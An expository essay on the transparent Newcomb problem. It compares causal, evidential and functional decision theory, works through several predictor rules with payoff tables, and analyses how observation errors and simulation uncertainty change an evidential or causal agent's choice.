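# The transparent Newcomb problem and predictions about what an agent would do after seeing the evidence

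## The problem and the decision theories that disagree about it

The transparent Newcomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An agent stands in front of two transparent boxes and can see $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B. It may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with an excellent record put the million in box B because it expected this agent to take only box B on seeing the million. If the million had got there some other way, hardly anyone would hesitate to take both boxes.

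Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state the problem precisely in *Functional Decision Theory*. Before the agent chooses, the predictor predicts what the agent would do if it saw that both boxes were full. If it predicts that the agent would take only box B, it puts $1,000,000 in box B. If it predicts that the agent would take both, it leaves box B empty. This is the full-box rule (other authors use other rules, and the answer can depend on which one is used). The predictor is right about such predictions 99% of the time. It then leaves, and the agent looks at the boxes and chooses.

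Taking only box B (one-boxing) pays $1,000,000 if the box is full and nothing if it is empty. Taking both boxes (two-boxing) pays $1,001,000 if box B is full and $1,000 if it is empty. So whatever the agent sees, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Dollars here stand for utility, meaning that the agent cares only about how much money it gets.

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two standard theories of rational choice, both recommend taking the extra thousand when the agent can see the million. Functional decision theory (FDT), a newer theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, recommends leaving the thousand. The same dispute arises over Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem with the same structure in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her afterwards.

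### Newcomb's original problem

The puzzle is a variant of one that William Newcomb of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's version, only box A is transparent. Box B is opaque, and the predictor has put a million dollars in it if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. The agent therefore chooses without knowing whether box B contains the money.

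Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Two-boxers point out that the predictor has already acted, so whether Box B is full or empty, an agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than it would by taking only Box B.

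Making box B transparent poses a challenge for one-boxers in particular. When the box is opaque, the agent can regard one-boxing as its way of getting the million, or at least as strong evidence that the million is there. Neither reason applies once the agent can see the money. Many one-boxers switch to two-boxing at this point, but when the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, few of his one-boxers reasoned as EDT does. They argued from the advantages of being committed to one-boxing, and after some discussion many of them agreed that the same argument supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent.

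### Three ways to calculate

CDT, EDT and FDT agree on a good deal. Each tells the agent to list its available acts, work out the expected utility of each, and take the act with the highest figure. They part ways over what it means to suppose that one performs an act one may not in fact perform, and the difference fits into three short formulas:

- EDT: E[V | act, obs]
- CDT: E[V | do(act), obs]
- FDT: E[V | do(decision function's output on obs)]

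V is the utility of the outcome, here the dollars the agent ends up with. E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability. The vertical bar means "given", and the agent supposes whatever is to the right of the bar while it calculates. "Act" is the option under consideration and "obs" is what the agent has observed. The operator do( ), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, marks an intervention. The agent imagines setting something to a value from outside, lets its effects change, and leaves everything else as it was.

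When the box is opaque, the agent observes nothing relevant, so "obs" drops out of the first two formulas and only labels the situation in the third.

An evidential agent treats its own act as a piece of news. Given that it one-boxes, the probability that the predictor filled box B is 0.99, so the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that it two-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.01, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. It one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing in their passage on the evidential agent. That is a slip: their own probabilities give $990,000, the figure they print for the functional agent a little later.)

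This result has two qualifications. An evidential agent that is already certain it will two-box does so, because it can't condition on one-boxing, an event of probability zero, and so has nothing to compare two-boxing with. Some evidentialists also hold that an agent who knows its own inclinations well enough learns nothing more from the act itself, and versions of EDT built on that idea lead to two-boxing. The plain formula gives one-boxing when the agent has some doubt about what it will do.

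A causal agent supposes the act differently. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the method as keeping the world as it is up to the moment of the physical act, changing only the act, and then letting time run forward. The predictor made its prediction and set up the boxes before that moment, so the agent gives the same probability p to box B being full whether it supposes one-boxing or two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the causal agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually finds box B empty and gets $1,000.

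The two-boxer argues from dominance. One option dominates another if it is better in some states of the world and worse in none. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that dominance is a neutral principle that all parties should accept, and they seem right. Two-boxing dominates only if the agent holds the contents of box B fixed while varying the act, and the theories disagree about whether to hold them fixed. Someone who already accepts the causal way of supposing will therefore find the argument decisive, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept it.

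A functional agent regards itself as carrying out a decision function, a procedure that takes in a situation and returns an action. When it deliberates, it intervenes on the function's output rather than on its bodily movement. An accurate predictor has in effect run the same function to make its prediction. So when the agent supposes that the function returns "one-box", it also supposes that the predictor very probably foresaw this, and box B is full with probability 0.99, compared with 0.01 if the function returns "two-box". The expected payoffs are the same as for EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the functional agent one-boxes.

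FDT and EDT agents thus calculate the same expected payoffs in the opaque-box problem, but for different reasons. An EDT agent treats the contents of the box as varying with its act because the two are correlated. An FDT agent does so because the prediction came from a model of the function it is now running. If the same correlation had arisen without anyone modelling the agent's decision, an EDT agent would still count it, but an FDT agent would not.

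### Logical dependence

FDT relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, though "logical dependence" is plainer. It needs its own name because neither "cause" nor "correlation" fits it. A prediction depends logically on a decision function when the prediction varies with the function's output because the predictor has worked out what the function returns.

They use pocket calculators as a comparison. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither display affects the other, but anyone who imagines the sum coming out differently has to imagine both displays changing, because both calculators compute the same function. Suppose both calculators are also pink. That match is a coincidence, so if the buyer in Paris had picked a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. A predictor that makes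 occasional mistakes is like a calculator that occasionally gives a wrong answer. Its output still depends on the common function, but less reliably.

On this account, the agent believes that its choice and the prediction are two results of one computation, and that it would be a mistake to imagine one being different without the other. Nothing travels backwards in time, and the agent does not believe that its choice today sends a signal to yesterday's predictor.

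FDT asks what would be true if a deterministic function returned a different output from the one it actually returns. If the function in fact returns "one-box", then supposing that it returns "two-box" means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and there is no accepted theory of how to work out what else would be true. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula takes as an input a graph that already shows what depends on the function's output, and they do not explain how an agent could construct such a graph from experience. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) go further in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, saying that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how a functional agent would find out what it needs to know. This gap does little harm in Newcomb's problem and its transparent version, because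 the problem description states what depends on the function's output. The objection has more force against FDT as a general guide to action, where the agent is given no such description.

### Updating, policies and updateless choice

An agent updates when it conditions its beliefs on its observations before comparing its options. In the transparent problem, an agent that has not yet looked is unsure whether box B is full. Once it has seen the million, an updating agent gives probability 1 to "full" and compares one-boxing with two-boxing on that basis. It no longer considers possibilities in which it would have seen an empty box. The formulas for EDT and CDT both condition on "obs", so both describe updating agents.

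The alternative is to choose by policy. A policy assigns an action to every possible observation. The transparent problem has two possible observations and two actions, which makes four policies:

- one-box whatever the agent sees;
- two-box whatever it sees;
- one-box on seeing box B full and two-box on seeing it empty;
- two-box on seeing it full and one-box on seeing it empty.

An updateless agent uses the beliefs it had before looking to work out which policy has the highest expected utility. It then looks and does what that policy prescribes for what it observes. Despite the name, the agent trusts its observation and uses it to tell which part of the policy applies, but does not use it to exclude other possibilities from the expected utility calculation.

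The formula for FDT is updateless in this sense because "Obs" occurs only inside the do( ), where it specifies the function's input. An agent that sees a full box considers its function's output on "full", an agent that sees an empty box considers the output on "empty", and neither conditions its beliefs on what it saw. Strictly, the formula selects one output at a time rather than a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would prefer the agent to choose among whole policies, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as choosing the whole policy and warn readers not to mistake the one-output version for a theory that updates.

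### Two separate questions

Logical dependence and updatelessness are easy to confuse because FDT includes both, but someone could accept either without the other. Logical dependence concerns which other facts the agent should imagine differently when it imagines choosing otherwise. Updatelessness concerns whether the agent should judge the choice by the beliefs it held before the observation or by those it holds after it.

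MacDermott and colleagues build a classification on this separation. They combine three answers about what varies with two answers about beliefs, and get six theories. These are the verdicts they give for Newcomb's original problem, with the opaque box:

| What varies with the choice | Updating | Updateless |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the choice is evidence for | EDT: one-box | Updateless EDT: one-box |
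| Whatever the choice physically causes | CDT: two-box | Updateless CDT: one-box |
| Whatever depends logically on the choice | Updating FDT: one-box | FDT: one-box |

In the causation row, CDT takes both boxes and its updateless version takes one, although the agent has made no observation that it could ignore. An updateless agent, as MacDermott and colleagues define it, evaluates its decision rule instead of its act and stops conditioning on what it has observed. With an opaque box, only the change from act to rule makes a difference. The agent's rule was already in place when the predictor examined it, so the rule, unlike the act, is causally upstream of the prediction. An agent that judges rules by their ordinary physical effects will therefore favour a rule that gets the box filled, without relying on logical dependence. A traditional causal theorist may well object that the agent can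 no longer affect what its rule was yesterday, which is a fair reason to count updateless CDT as a rival to CDT rather than a refinement of it.

Updating FDT accepts logical dependence but conditions on its observations, while "FDT" on its own always refers to the updateless theory. The updating version is largely a construction of the classification. MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier statement of it, though they note that it resembles a proposal by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It does what FDT does when the box is opaque. If the two theories ever differ, one would expect them to do so when the box is transparent.

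### Where the visible box came from

Accounts of the problem's origin differ, mainly because its two ingredients have separate histories. One is the visible box, which MacDermott and colleagues credit to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" is also one of the founding texts of causal decision theory. Gibbard and Harper held that a person considering an act should ask what would happen if he performed it, and they distinguished the expected utility calculated this way from evidential expected utility.

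The problem also needs a rule for when the predictor fills box B. In David Gauthier's 1989 paper "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor", the predictor fills it if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box, with no mention of what the agent sees first. Frank Arntzenius used the same rule in 2008. The rule carries over directly from the opaque problem, but it can fail once the agent can react to the prediction, because an agent that one-boxes only when the million is missing makes any such prediction wrong. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) avoids this difficulty by having the predictor consider what the agent would do after one specified observation.

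Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the transparent problem to Drescher. The version they analyse, in which the prediction is conditional, is his, but the idea of letting the agent see the money before it chooses is almost thirty years older.

### The main question

An agent that follows functional decision theory is in nearly the same position facing an opaque box as it would be if it could see the million inside. It knows that it will one-box and that the predictor is 99% accurate, so it is 99% confident that the million is there. It still leaves the thousand, because when it imagines taking both boxes, it imagines its decision function returning a different answer, in which case the opaque box would probably be empty. Seeing the million would raise its confidence from 99% to certainty.

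Removing the last one per cent of uncertainty may undermine whatever justified one-boxing before, because certainty may be different in kind. An agent that conditions on seeing the million has no possibility left in its beliefs in which box B is empty, so it is unclear what its choice could still vary. FDT avoids this difficulty because it does not condition on the observation. Its one-boxing when the money is visible could therefore be due to its updatelessness, and MacDermott and colleagues say outright that it is. Or the logical dependence between choice and prediction could be enough by itself. An agent might update on what it sees, be certain of the million, and still hold that the box would have been empty had its decision function returned "two-box".

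## What exactly the predictor predicts

Whether an agent gains anything by giving up the $1,000 when it can see the million depends on what the predictor tried to predict before filling box B. When the box is opaque, the agent faces only one situation, so the predictor has only one response to predict. When the box is transparent, the agent may see either a full box or an empty one, and the predictor may have considered the agent's response to just one of these or to both. The best policy depends on which responses the predictor considered.

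### A prediction that cannot come true

Under the simple rule that Gauthier and Arntzenius used, the predictor fills box B if and only if the agent will one-box. This rule fails for an agent that two-boxes on seeing box B full and one-boxes on seeing it empty, because either prediction becomes false once the predictor acts on it. If the predictor predicts one-boxing, it fills the box, and the agent sees the million and takes both boxes. If it predicts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only the empty box.

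In the essay *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an agent like this is a rebel, and one that does the reverse (one-boxing on full, two-boxing on empty) is a conformist. With the two agents that ignore what they see, they make up the four possible policies:

| Policy | Predictor expects one-boxing and fills box B | Predictor expects two-boxing and leaves box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever it sees | Prediction true | Prediction false |
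| Two-box whatever it sees | Prediction false | Prediction true |
| Conformist | Prediction true | Prediction true |
| Rebel | Prediction false | Prediction false |

The simple rule determines what goes into the box only for agents that ignore what they see. A conformist does what was predicted, so either prediction would be right, while a rebel does the opposite, so either would be wrong. The rebel may seem foolish for leaving with nothing when the box is empty, but comparing policies by what they earn requires a payoff for each of them, and the simple rule doesn't determine the rebel's.

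Even a predictor that knew the rebel's policy in every detail would have no true prediction to act on, because what the rebel does depends on the prediction it acts on. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses a similar agent, Bob, who faces a prediction machine and is inclined to do the opposite of what it predicts. The essay compares his case to well-known problems of self-reference such as the halting problem. (The usual proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop uses a program that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite.) Of the two ways to resolve Bob's case, one conflicts with the belief that enough information always makes an agent predictable, and the other conflicts with the belief that Bob is free to choose. The transparent Newcomb problem is easier to resolve, because whoever poses it can change what the predictor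 has to predict.

### The loop in the causal graph

A causal graph represents each variable in a problem as a point, with an arrow from each variable to those that directly depend on it. In the transparent problem, an arrow runs from the prediction to the decision, because the prediction determines what is in box B and the agent sees the contents before choosing. If the predictor foresees the decision itself, an arrow also runs from the decision back to the prediction, and the two arrows form a loop. The opaque problem has no loop, because the agent can't see what is in box B, so its decision doesn't depend on the prediction.

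Graphs of this kind must not contain loops. To calculate with a graph, one starts from the variables that depend on nothing else and follows the arrows, using the probability of each variable given those it directly depends on. If the graph has no loops, any choice of these probabilities is consistent. A loop has no variable to start from, and probabilities that seem fine individually can contradict each other.

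Suppose that box B is full in 99% of the cases in which an agent one-boxes, and empty in 99% of the cases in which it two-boxes. A rebel one-boxes only when the box is empty and two-boxes only when it is full, so the predictor's accuracy with rebels is zero, which contradicts the supposition. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this is not fundamentally a problem about causation. The supposed frequencies conflict with the rebel's behavior whatever one believes is producing them.

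### Two ways to repair the rule

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, keeps the simple rule but restricts who may play. In his version of Gibbard and Harper's visible-box case, an agent may take the boxes only if its dispositions leave a correct prediction possible, which excludes the rebel. The conformist may play, but either prediction about it would come true, so Meacham has to add that the predictor is stingy and leaves box B empty. These stipulations don't weaken his argument, because he uses the case to show that evidential agents end up poor in it just as causal agents do, and both kinds of agent are allowed to play.

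The ban is less satisfactory as a general repair. Whoever enforces it must already know how the agent would respond to a full box and to an empty one, and a predictor with that knowledge could act on it directly. Meacham's stingy predictor nearly does this, since among the agents Meacham admits, it fills the box only for the agent that one-boxes whether the box is full or empty.

A predictor could also search for a prediction that comes true, as in one scheme in *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*. The predictor simulates the agent seeing one arrangement of the boxes, stops if the agent's response fits that arrangement, and otherwise tries the other. A conformist then gets $1,000,000 if the predictor starts with a full box and $1,000 if it starts with an empty one. A rebel's response fits neither arrangement, so the predictor still needs a default for rebels.

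Drescher's repair, which Yudkowsky and Soares adopt, is the full-box rule, under which the predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. A rebel would two-box on seeing a full box, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The rebel then one-boxes, but the prediction is still correct because it was only about what the rebel would do on seeing a full box. A conformist would one-box on seeing a full box, so the predictor fills it. No agent has to be excluded, and the predictor doesn't need to be stingy or have a default.

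MacDermott and colleagues generalise this repair into the principle that an accurate prediction depends on the agent's decision rule rather than on its decision. (When the agent has only one choice, its decision rule is its policy.) They add a variable for the decision rule to the graph, with arrows to both the prediction and the decision. The decision still depends on the prediction, because the agent still looks at the box, but no arrow leads from the decision back to the prediction. One can then pair any policy with any probability of a full box without contradiction.

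The principle is neutral between the decision theories, because the dependence may be causal, logical or evidential. A causal theorist can accept the principle and still recommend two-boxing when the box is full.

### Four policies under three rules

With four policies, there are sixteen ways to pick out the ones for which the predictor will try to fill the box. The full-box rule is one of them, and two others matter here:

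- Under the empty-box rule, the predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it empty.
- Under the both-cases rule, the predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box whatever it saw.

Suppose that the predictor has a 99% chance of being right about the question it has to answer, whatever the agent's policy. Take a conformist under the full-box rule. It would one-box on seeing a full box. With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills box B, and the conformist takes $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and leaves the box empty, and the conformist takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The same method gives the other payoffs:

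| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both-cases rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever it sees | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One-box on full, two-box on empty (conformist) | $990,010 | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Two-box on full, one-box on empty (rebel) | $10,010 | $990,990 | $10,010 |
| Two-box whatever it sees | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Under the full-box rule, the conformist does best, by $10. This margin comes entirely from the predictor's mistakes. One time in a hundred, box B is empty even though the agent would have left the $1,000 if the box had been full, and in that case the conformist takes the $1,000. So under the full-box rule, an agent has no reason to refuse the $1,000 when box B is empty.

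Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the same payoffs more compactly. If q is the probability that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box, one-boxing on a full box is worth $990,000 + $10q and two-boxing on it is worth $10,010 + $990q. (Their text misprints the $10,010.) Setting q to 0 or 1 gives the four payoffs in the full-box column. One-boxing on a full box is worth at least $979,000 more for any q, so an agent can decide what to do about a full box without knowing how it would treat an empty one.

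Under the empty-box rule, the agent that does best is the rebel, which made the simple rule unworkable. It gets the million because it is willing to leave with nothing if box B is empty. Once it sees the million, it takes the extra thousand too, since holding back would gain it nothing. An agent that one-boxes whatever it sees gives up that $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and gets nothing in return, so it ends up $990 behind on average. Under this rule, the dispute over one-boxing is about what to do when box B is empty.

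The both-cases rule favours the agent that one-boxes whatever it sees. The conformist and the rebel each leave money behind in one of the two situations and still find box B empty 99% of the time, so they do slightly worse than an agent that always two-boxes. The 99% in this column is the accuracy of a single prediction about whether the agent would one-box in both situations. If the predictor made two separate predictions, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the probability of it filling box B for an agent that always one-boxes would be 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and that agent's expected payoff would drop to $980,100.

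These verdicts don't require a predictor that is 99% accurate, since each winning policy stays ahead at any accuracy above about 50.05%. Which rule the predictor follows matters far more than its accuracy, so advice to "one-box in the transparent Newcomb problem" means little unless it specifies the rule.

### What 99% accuracy means

Under the full-box rule, we cannot check some of the predictor's predictions by watching the agent. If the predictor expects one-boxing, it fills the box, the agent sees the million, and its choice shows whether the prediction was right. If it expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, so the agent never faces the situation the prediction was about. On Drescher's understanding of the problem, the predictor makes a mistake whenever it leaves the box empty for an agent that would have one-boxed on seeing it full, even if that agent two-boxes on seeing it empty.

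In their calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor has a 99% chance of being accurate, whichever way the agent would respond to a full box. A good track record doesn't establish this. Imagine that 1,000 agents have played, half of whom would one-box on seeing a full box. A cautious predictor filled the box for only 100 of them, of whom 99 one-boxed and one took both boxes. Observers who checked the full boxes would put the predictor's success rate at 99%. Yet 401 of the 500 agents who would have one-boxed found box B empty, so an agent of that kind had only a 19.8% chance of getting the million.

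Even with this predictor, agents that would two-box on an empty box do better if they are disposed to one-box on a full one. Their expected payoff is then about $198,800, compared with $3,000 if they are disposed to two-box on a full one. But these payoffs are far from those in the table, although the predictor's visible record is just as good.

Players who find the box empty may protest that they would have left the thousand if they had seen the million. With the cautious predictor, many of them are right. If the predictor is as accurate about the agents it turns away as about those it rewards, they are probably wrong, unless would-be two-boxers are very rare. We can't tell whether they are right from what they do in front of the empty box. We would have to examine how they make decisions or, if the agent is a computer program, run it with a full box as its input.

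Under the empty-box rule, a prediction that leads the predictor to put the million in the box is never tested, because the agent never sees the box empty. Under the both-cases rule, an agent that sees a full box and takes both boxes proves the predictor wrong. If it one-boxes instead, it confirms the prediction about the full box, but the prediction about the empty box remains untested.

### Why the predictor must be able to fail

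If the predictor could never be wrong under the full-box rule, a full box would guarantee that the agent would one-box. Once the agent saw the million, its own beliefs would rule out taking both boxes. To evaluate that option, an evidential agent would have to condition on an event of probability zero. On a strict reading of the problem, nobody in front of a full box would have a choice.

This complication doesn't arise if the predictor has a small chance of error. Suppose an agent initially thinks it is equally likely to be one that would one-box or one that would two-box on seeing a full box. When it sees that box B is full, its probability that it will two-box drops to 1%, which is low but still allows it to condition on two-boxing.

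Comparing whole policies in advance requires no such allowance, because each policy has a definite payoff even when the predictor is infallible. Under the full-box rule, the conformist and the agent that always one-boxes both get $1,000,000, the agent that always two-boxes gets $1,000, and the rebel gets nothing. Infallibility causes trouble only for an agent that compares its acts after taking in what it sees.

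### Learning about the future from the box

A visible prediction carries information about anything the agent makes its choice depend on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota noticed that an agent could exploit this. Suppose the full-box rule applies and the agent has until the end of the day to choose. It resolves that if it sees box B full, it will one-box if and only if the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, closes higher that day. The predictor has to know whether the index will rise to know what this agent would do with a full box. So an agent that sees the million has good reason to expect a rise. It can borrow money, buy call options (which gain value when prices go up), wait for the market to close, and then one-box or two-box as it resolved.

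If a rise and a fall were equally likely beforehand, and the predictor is 99% accurate about this agent too, seeing a full box makes a rise 99% likely. A conformist expects $990,010 from the boxes, while an agent that ties its response to the index in this way, and two-boxes on an empty box, expects only about $500,500, because on half of all days it is in effect a two-boxer. It still comes out ahead if a day's advance knowledge of the stock market is worth more than about $490,000 to it, which it easily could be for anyone who can borrow enough.

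An empty box is harder to profit from. It indicates how the index would have closed if box B had been full, when the agent would have been buying call options. Before betting on a fall, the agent must be confident that its own trades don't move the index and that it would have made the same resolution whether it saw the box full or empty.

A predictor that understood only the agent's mind would know about the resolution but would have to guess about the index, so its accuracy with this agent would fall to about 50%. Stipulating 99% accuracy for every possible agent therefore assumes that the predictor has foreknowledge of everything an agent might consult before choosing. For the payoffs in the table, it is enough that the agent chooses at once, based only on the contents of box B, and that the predictor is good at judging how such an agent would respond.

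## How updating evidential and causal agents choose

An agent that updates has little left to calculate once it has seen the million. It gives probability 1 to box B being full, so it expects $1,000,000 if it takes only box B and $1,001,000 if it takes both:

- EDT: E[V | one-box, full] = $1,000,000 and E[V | two-box, full] = $1,001,000
- CDT: E[V | do(one-box), full] = $1,000,000 and E[V | do(two-box), full] = $1,001,000

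Both agents take both boxes. These figures don't depend on the predictor's accuracy, so they would be the same if the predictor had tossed a coin. MacDermott and colleagues describe the agent as choosing between a sure million and a sure million plus a thousand.

Looking into box B reverses the evidential agent's preference. It one-boxed when the box was opaque, but now it prefers two-boxing by $1,000. The causal agent never gave the prediction any weight, so it still prefers two-boxing by $1,000, as it did when the box was opaque.

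### How the visible money screens off the prediction

One fact screens off another when knowing the first means the second adds no information about the matter in question. With an opaque box, the evidential agent's act is evidence about the contents because it indicates the agent's decision rule, the rule indicates what the predictor probably expected, and the prediction determines what is in the box. An agent that can see into the box already knows what it contains, so its act gives it no further evidence about the money.

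In MacDermott and colleagues' causal graph, two routes connect the decision to the payoff. One is direct, since taking box A adds $1,000. The other, a "backdoor path", runs from the decision back to the decision rule, then forward through the prediction to the contents of box B. An agent that looks at the box conditions on the prediction, which blocks the backdoor path and leaves only the direct route, which favours two-boxing.

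Suppose that 1,000 agents play under the full-box rule with a 99% accurate predictor, and that half of them would one-box on seeing a full box. Of the 500 who would one-box, 495 find the box full, compared with only 5 of the 500 who would two-box. Across all 1,000 agents, the would-be one-boxers end up far richer. But an evidential agent that has seen the million compares its acts only among the 500 agents who saw it too, which leaves out the 495 would-be two-boxers who found the box empty. Within that group, the 495 one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 each and the 5 two-boxers with $1,001,000 each.

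If the agent two-boxes after seeing a full box, it still learns from its act that the predictor was wrong about it. This news is surprising, but it doesn't change how much money the agent gets.

An evidential agent therefore two-boxes if it learns that box B is full or that it is empty, but one-boxes if it learns neither. This appears to violate the sure-thing principle, which holds that someone who would prefer one option to another in every possible state of the world should prefer it without knowing the state. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, discusses a story by the philosopher John Pollock that illustrates this. In the story, the predictor relies on a gene, and a test would reveal which variant the agent has and therefore what is in the opaque box. Pollock thinks that everyone would agree to take both boxes after either result. He infers that the agent should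 take both without the test and should not pay $500 for it, and Neal agrees.

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that the agent faces different problems before and after the test. Its act is evidence of what is in the box only before the test, so there is nothing wrong with choosing differently afterwards.

The reply seems fair. The sure-thing principle is most plausible when the act carries no evidence about the state, and insisting on it elsewhere assumes that EDT is wrong. But the reply has a drawback in the transparent problem, where the evidential agent loses its chance of the million because it will see the box before choosing. The agent would willingly commit itself beforehand, or pay not to look.

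### An agent certain that it will one-box

An EDT agent that sees a full box two-boxes unless it is already certain that it will one-box. In that case it can't condition on two-boxing, so it one-boxes, as it was certain it would. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn with the general observation that extreme enough prior beliefs can make an evidential agent do anything.

This exception gives little support to one-boxing, because the agent hasn't compared the two acts and found one-boxing better. The exception also disappears if the agent gives two-boxing a probability of even one in a billion, because it can then compare the acts, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. The causal agent has no such exception, since it can suppose an intervention that makes it take both boxes even when it is certain that it won't.

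### An agent that might misread the box

The evidential agent two-boxes because it is certain of what it sees. Real observers make mistakes, and a very small chance of a mistake is enough to change the agent's choice. The following calculation is original to this report.

Suppose that the agent misreads the box at rate e. An empty box looks full to it with probability e, and a full box looks empty with the same probability, whatever the agent is disposed to do. The predictor follows the full-box rule, is 99% accurate, and predicts what the agent would do if the box looked full. The box now looks full, and the agent conditions on each act in turn:

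- P(full | one-box, looks full) = 0.99(1 − e) / [0.99(1 − e) + 0.01e]
- P(full | two-box, looks full) = 0.01(1 − e) / [0.01(1 − e) + 0.99e]

One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 times the first probability. Two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 times the second, plus $1,000. The agent therefore one-boxes if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001. When e is small, the first is about 1 − e/99 and the second about 1 − 99e, so the gap between them is very nearly 99e. It exceeds 0.001 once e exceeds about 1 in 99,000. (Solving the equation without the approximation gives 1 in 98,900.)

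Of a million agents that would two-box, 10,000 face a full box and 990,000 an empty one. If they misread one box in 99,000, ten of the empty boxes look full. About one in a thousand of the two-boxers who think they see the $1,000,000 is therefore wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1,000,000 cancels the extra $1,000 from two-boxing. Agents that would one-box rarely face an empty box, so at the same error rate only about one in ten million of those who think they see the $1,000,000 is wrong.

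| Rate of misreading | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two-box |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,901 | Two-box |
| 1 in 10,000 | $999,999 | $991,196 | One-box |
| 1 in 100 | $999,898 | $501,000 | One-box |
| 1 in 2 | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-box |

In the last row, looking at the box is no better than tossing a coin, so the values are the same as in the opaque problem. The threshold also depends on the predictor's accuracy: it is about 1 in 8,900 at 90% accuracy and about 1 in a million at 99.9%. If the predictor is never wrong, any chance of misreading exceeds the threshold, because a two-boxer who seems to see the million must be mistaken.

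The causal agent may also doubt what it sees, but it two-boxes at every rate of misreading because it assigns the same probability to a full box whether it supposes that it one-boxes or two-boxes.

An evidential agent may switch its choice after a second look. Suppose each look has an independent error rate of 1 in 1,000. The agent would one-box after one look. If a second look agrees with the first, the chance that both were wrong is about one in a million, and the agent would two-box.

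A defender of the usual verdict can stipulate that the agent makes no mistakes. Such stipulations are common. Neal, for example, requires participants in a genuine Newcomb problem to ignore the possibility that they are wrong about the setup. Without the stipulation, it is hard to say which side of the threshold a careful person would be on, particularly because mistaking convincing play money for real money would count as a misreading. An evidential agent that updates on everything it sees can thus one-box in front of what looks like a million dollars, without appealing to logical dependence, but only because it isn't quite sure that the money is there.

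### An agent that might be the predictor's simulation

The agent could also doubt whether the box in front of it is the real one. To predict how the agent would respond to a full box, the predictor could simulate it in detail, show the simulation a full box and record what it does. *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) points out that the simulation would be useless if the simulated agent knew it was a simulation. So an agent looking at a million dollars can't rule out that it is the simulation. If it is, the predictor hasn't yet decided what to put in the real box and is waiting to see what the agent does.

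Even a causal agent has a reason to one-box if it might be the predictor's simulation, because in that case leaving the thousand causes the predictor to fill the real box. As one participant in the online discussion *Simulation aware causal decision theory* explains, the simulated choice comes before the predictor's decision, so nothing works backwards in time.

Several writers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) and Neal (2006), have used this argument for the opaque problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a simple version of the arithmetic. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 and lose 0.5 × $1,000 by one-boxing, so one-boxing is better by $499,500.

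The same reasoning applies when the box is transparent. Let s be the probability the agent gives to being the simulation once it has seen a full box, and suppose that it wants the real agent to end up with as much money as possible. Suppose too that it expects its real counterpart to one-box on a full box and two-box on an empty one. If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing gets the real agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If the agent is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. It should therefore one-box if

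s × $999,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

which holds when s is greater than 1 in 1,000. Other expectations about the real agent barely move this threshold. If it would two-box whatever it saw, for instance, the gain is $1,000,000 and the threshold is 1 in 1,001. If the predictor acts on the simulation's answer only 99% of the time, the threshold rises to about 1 in 980.

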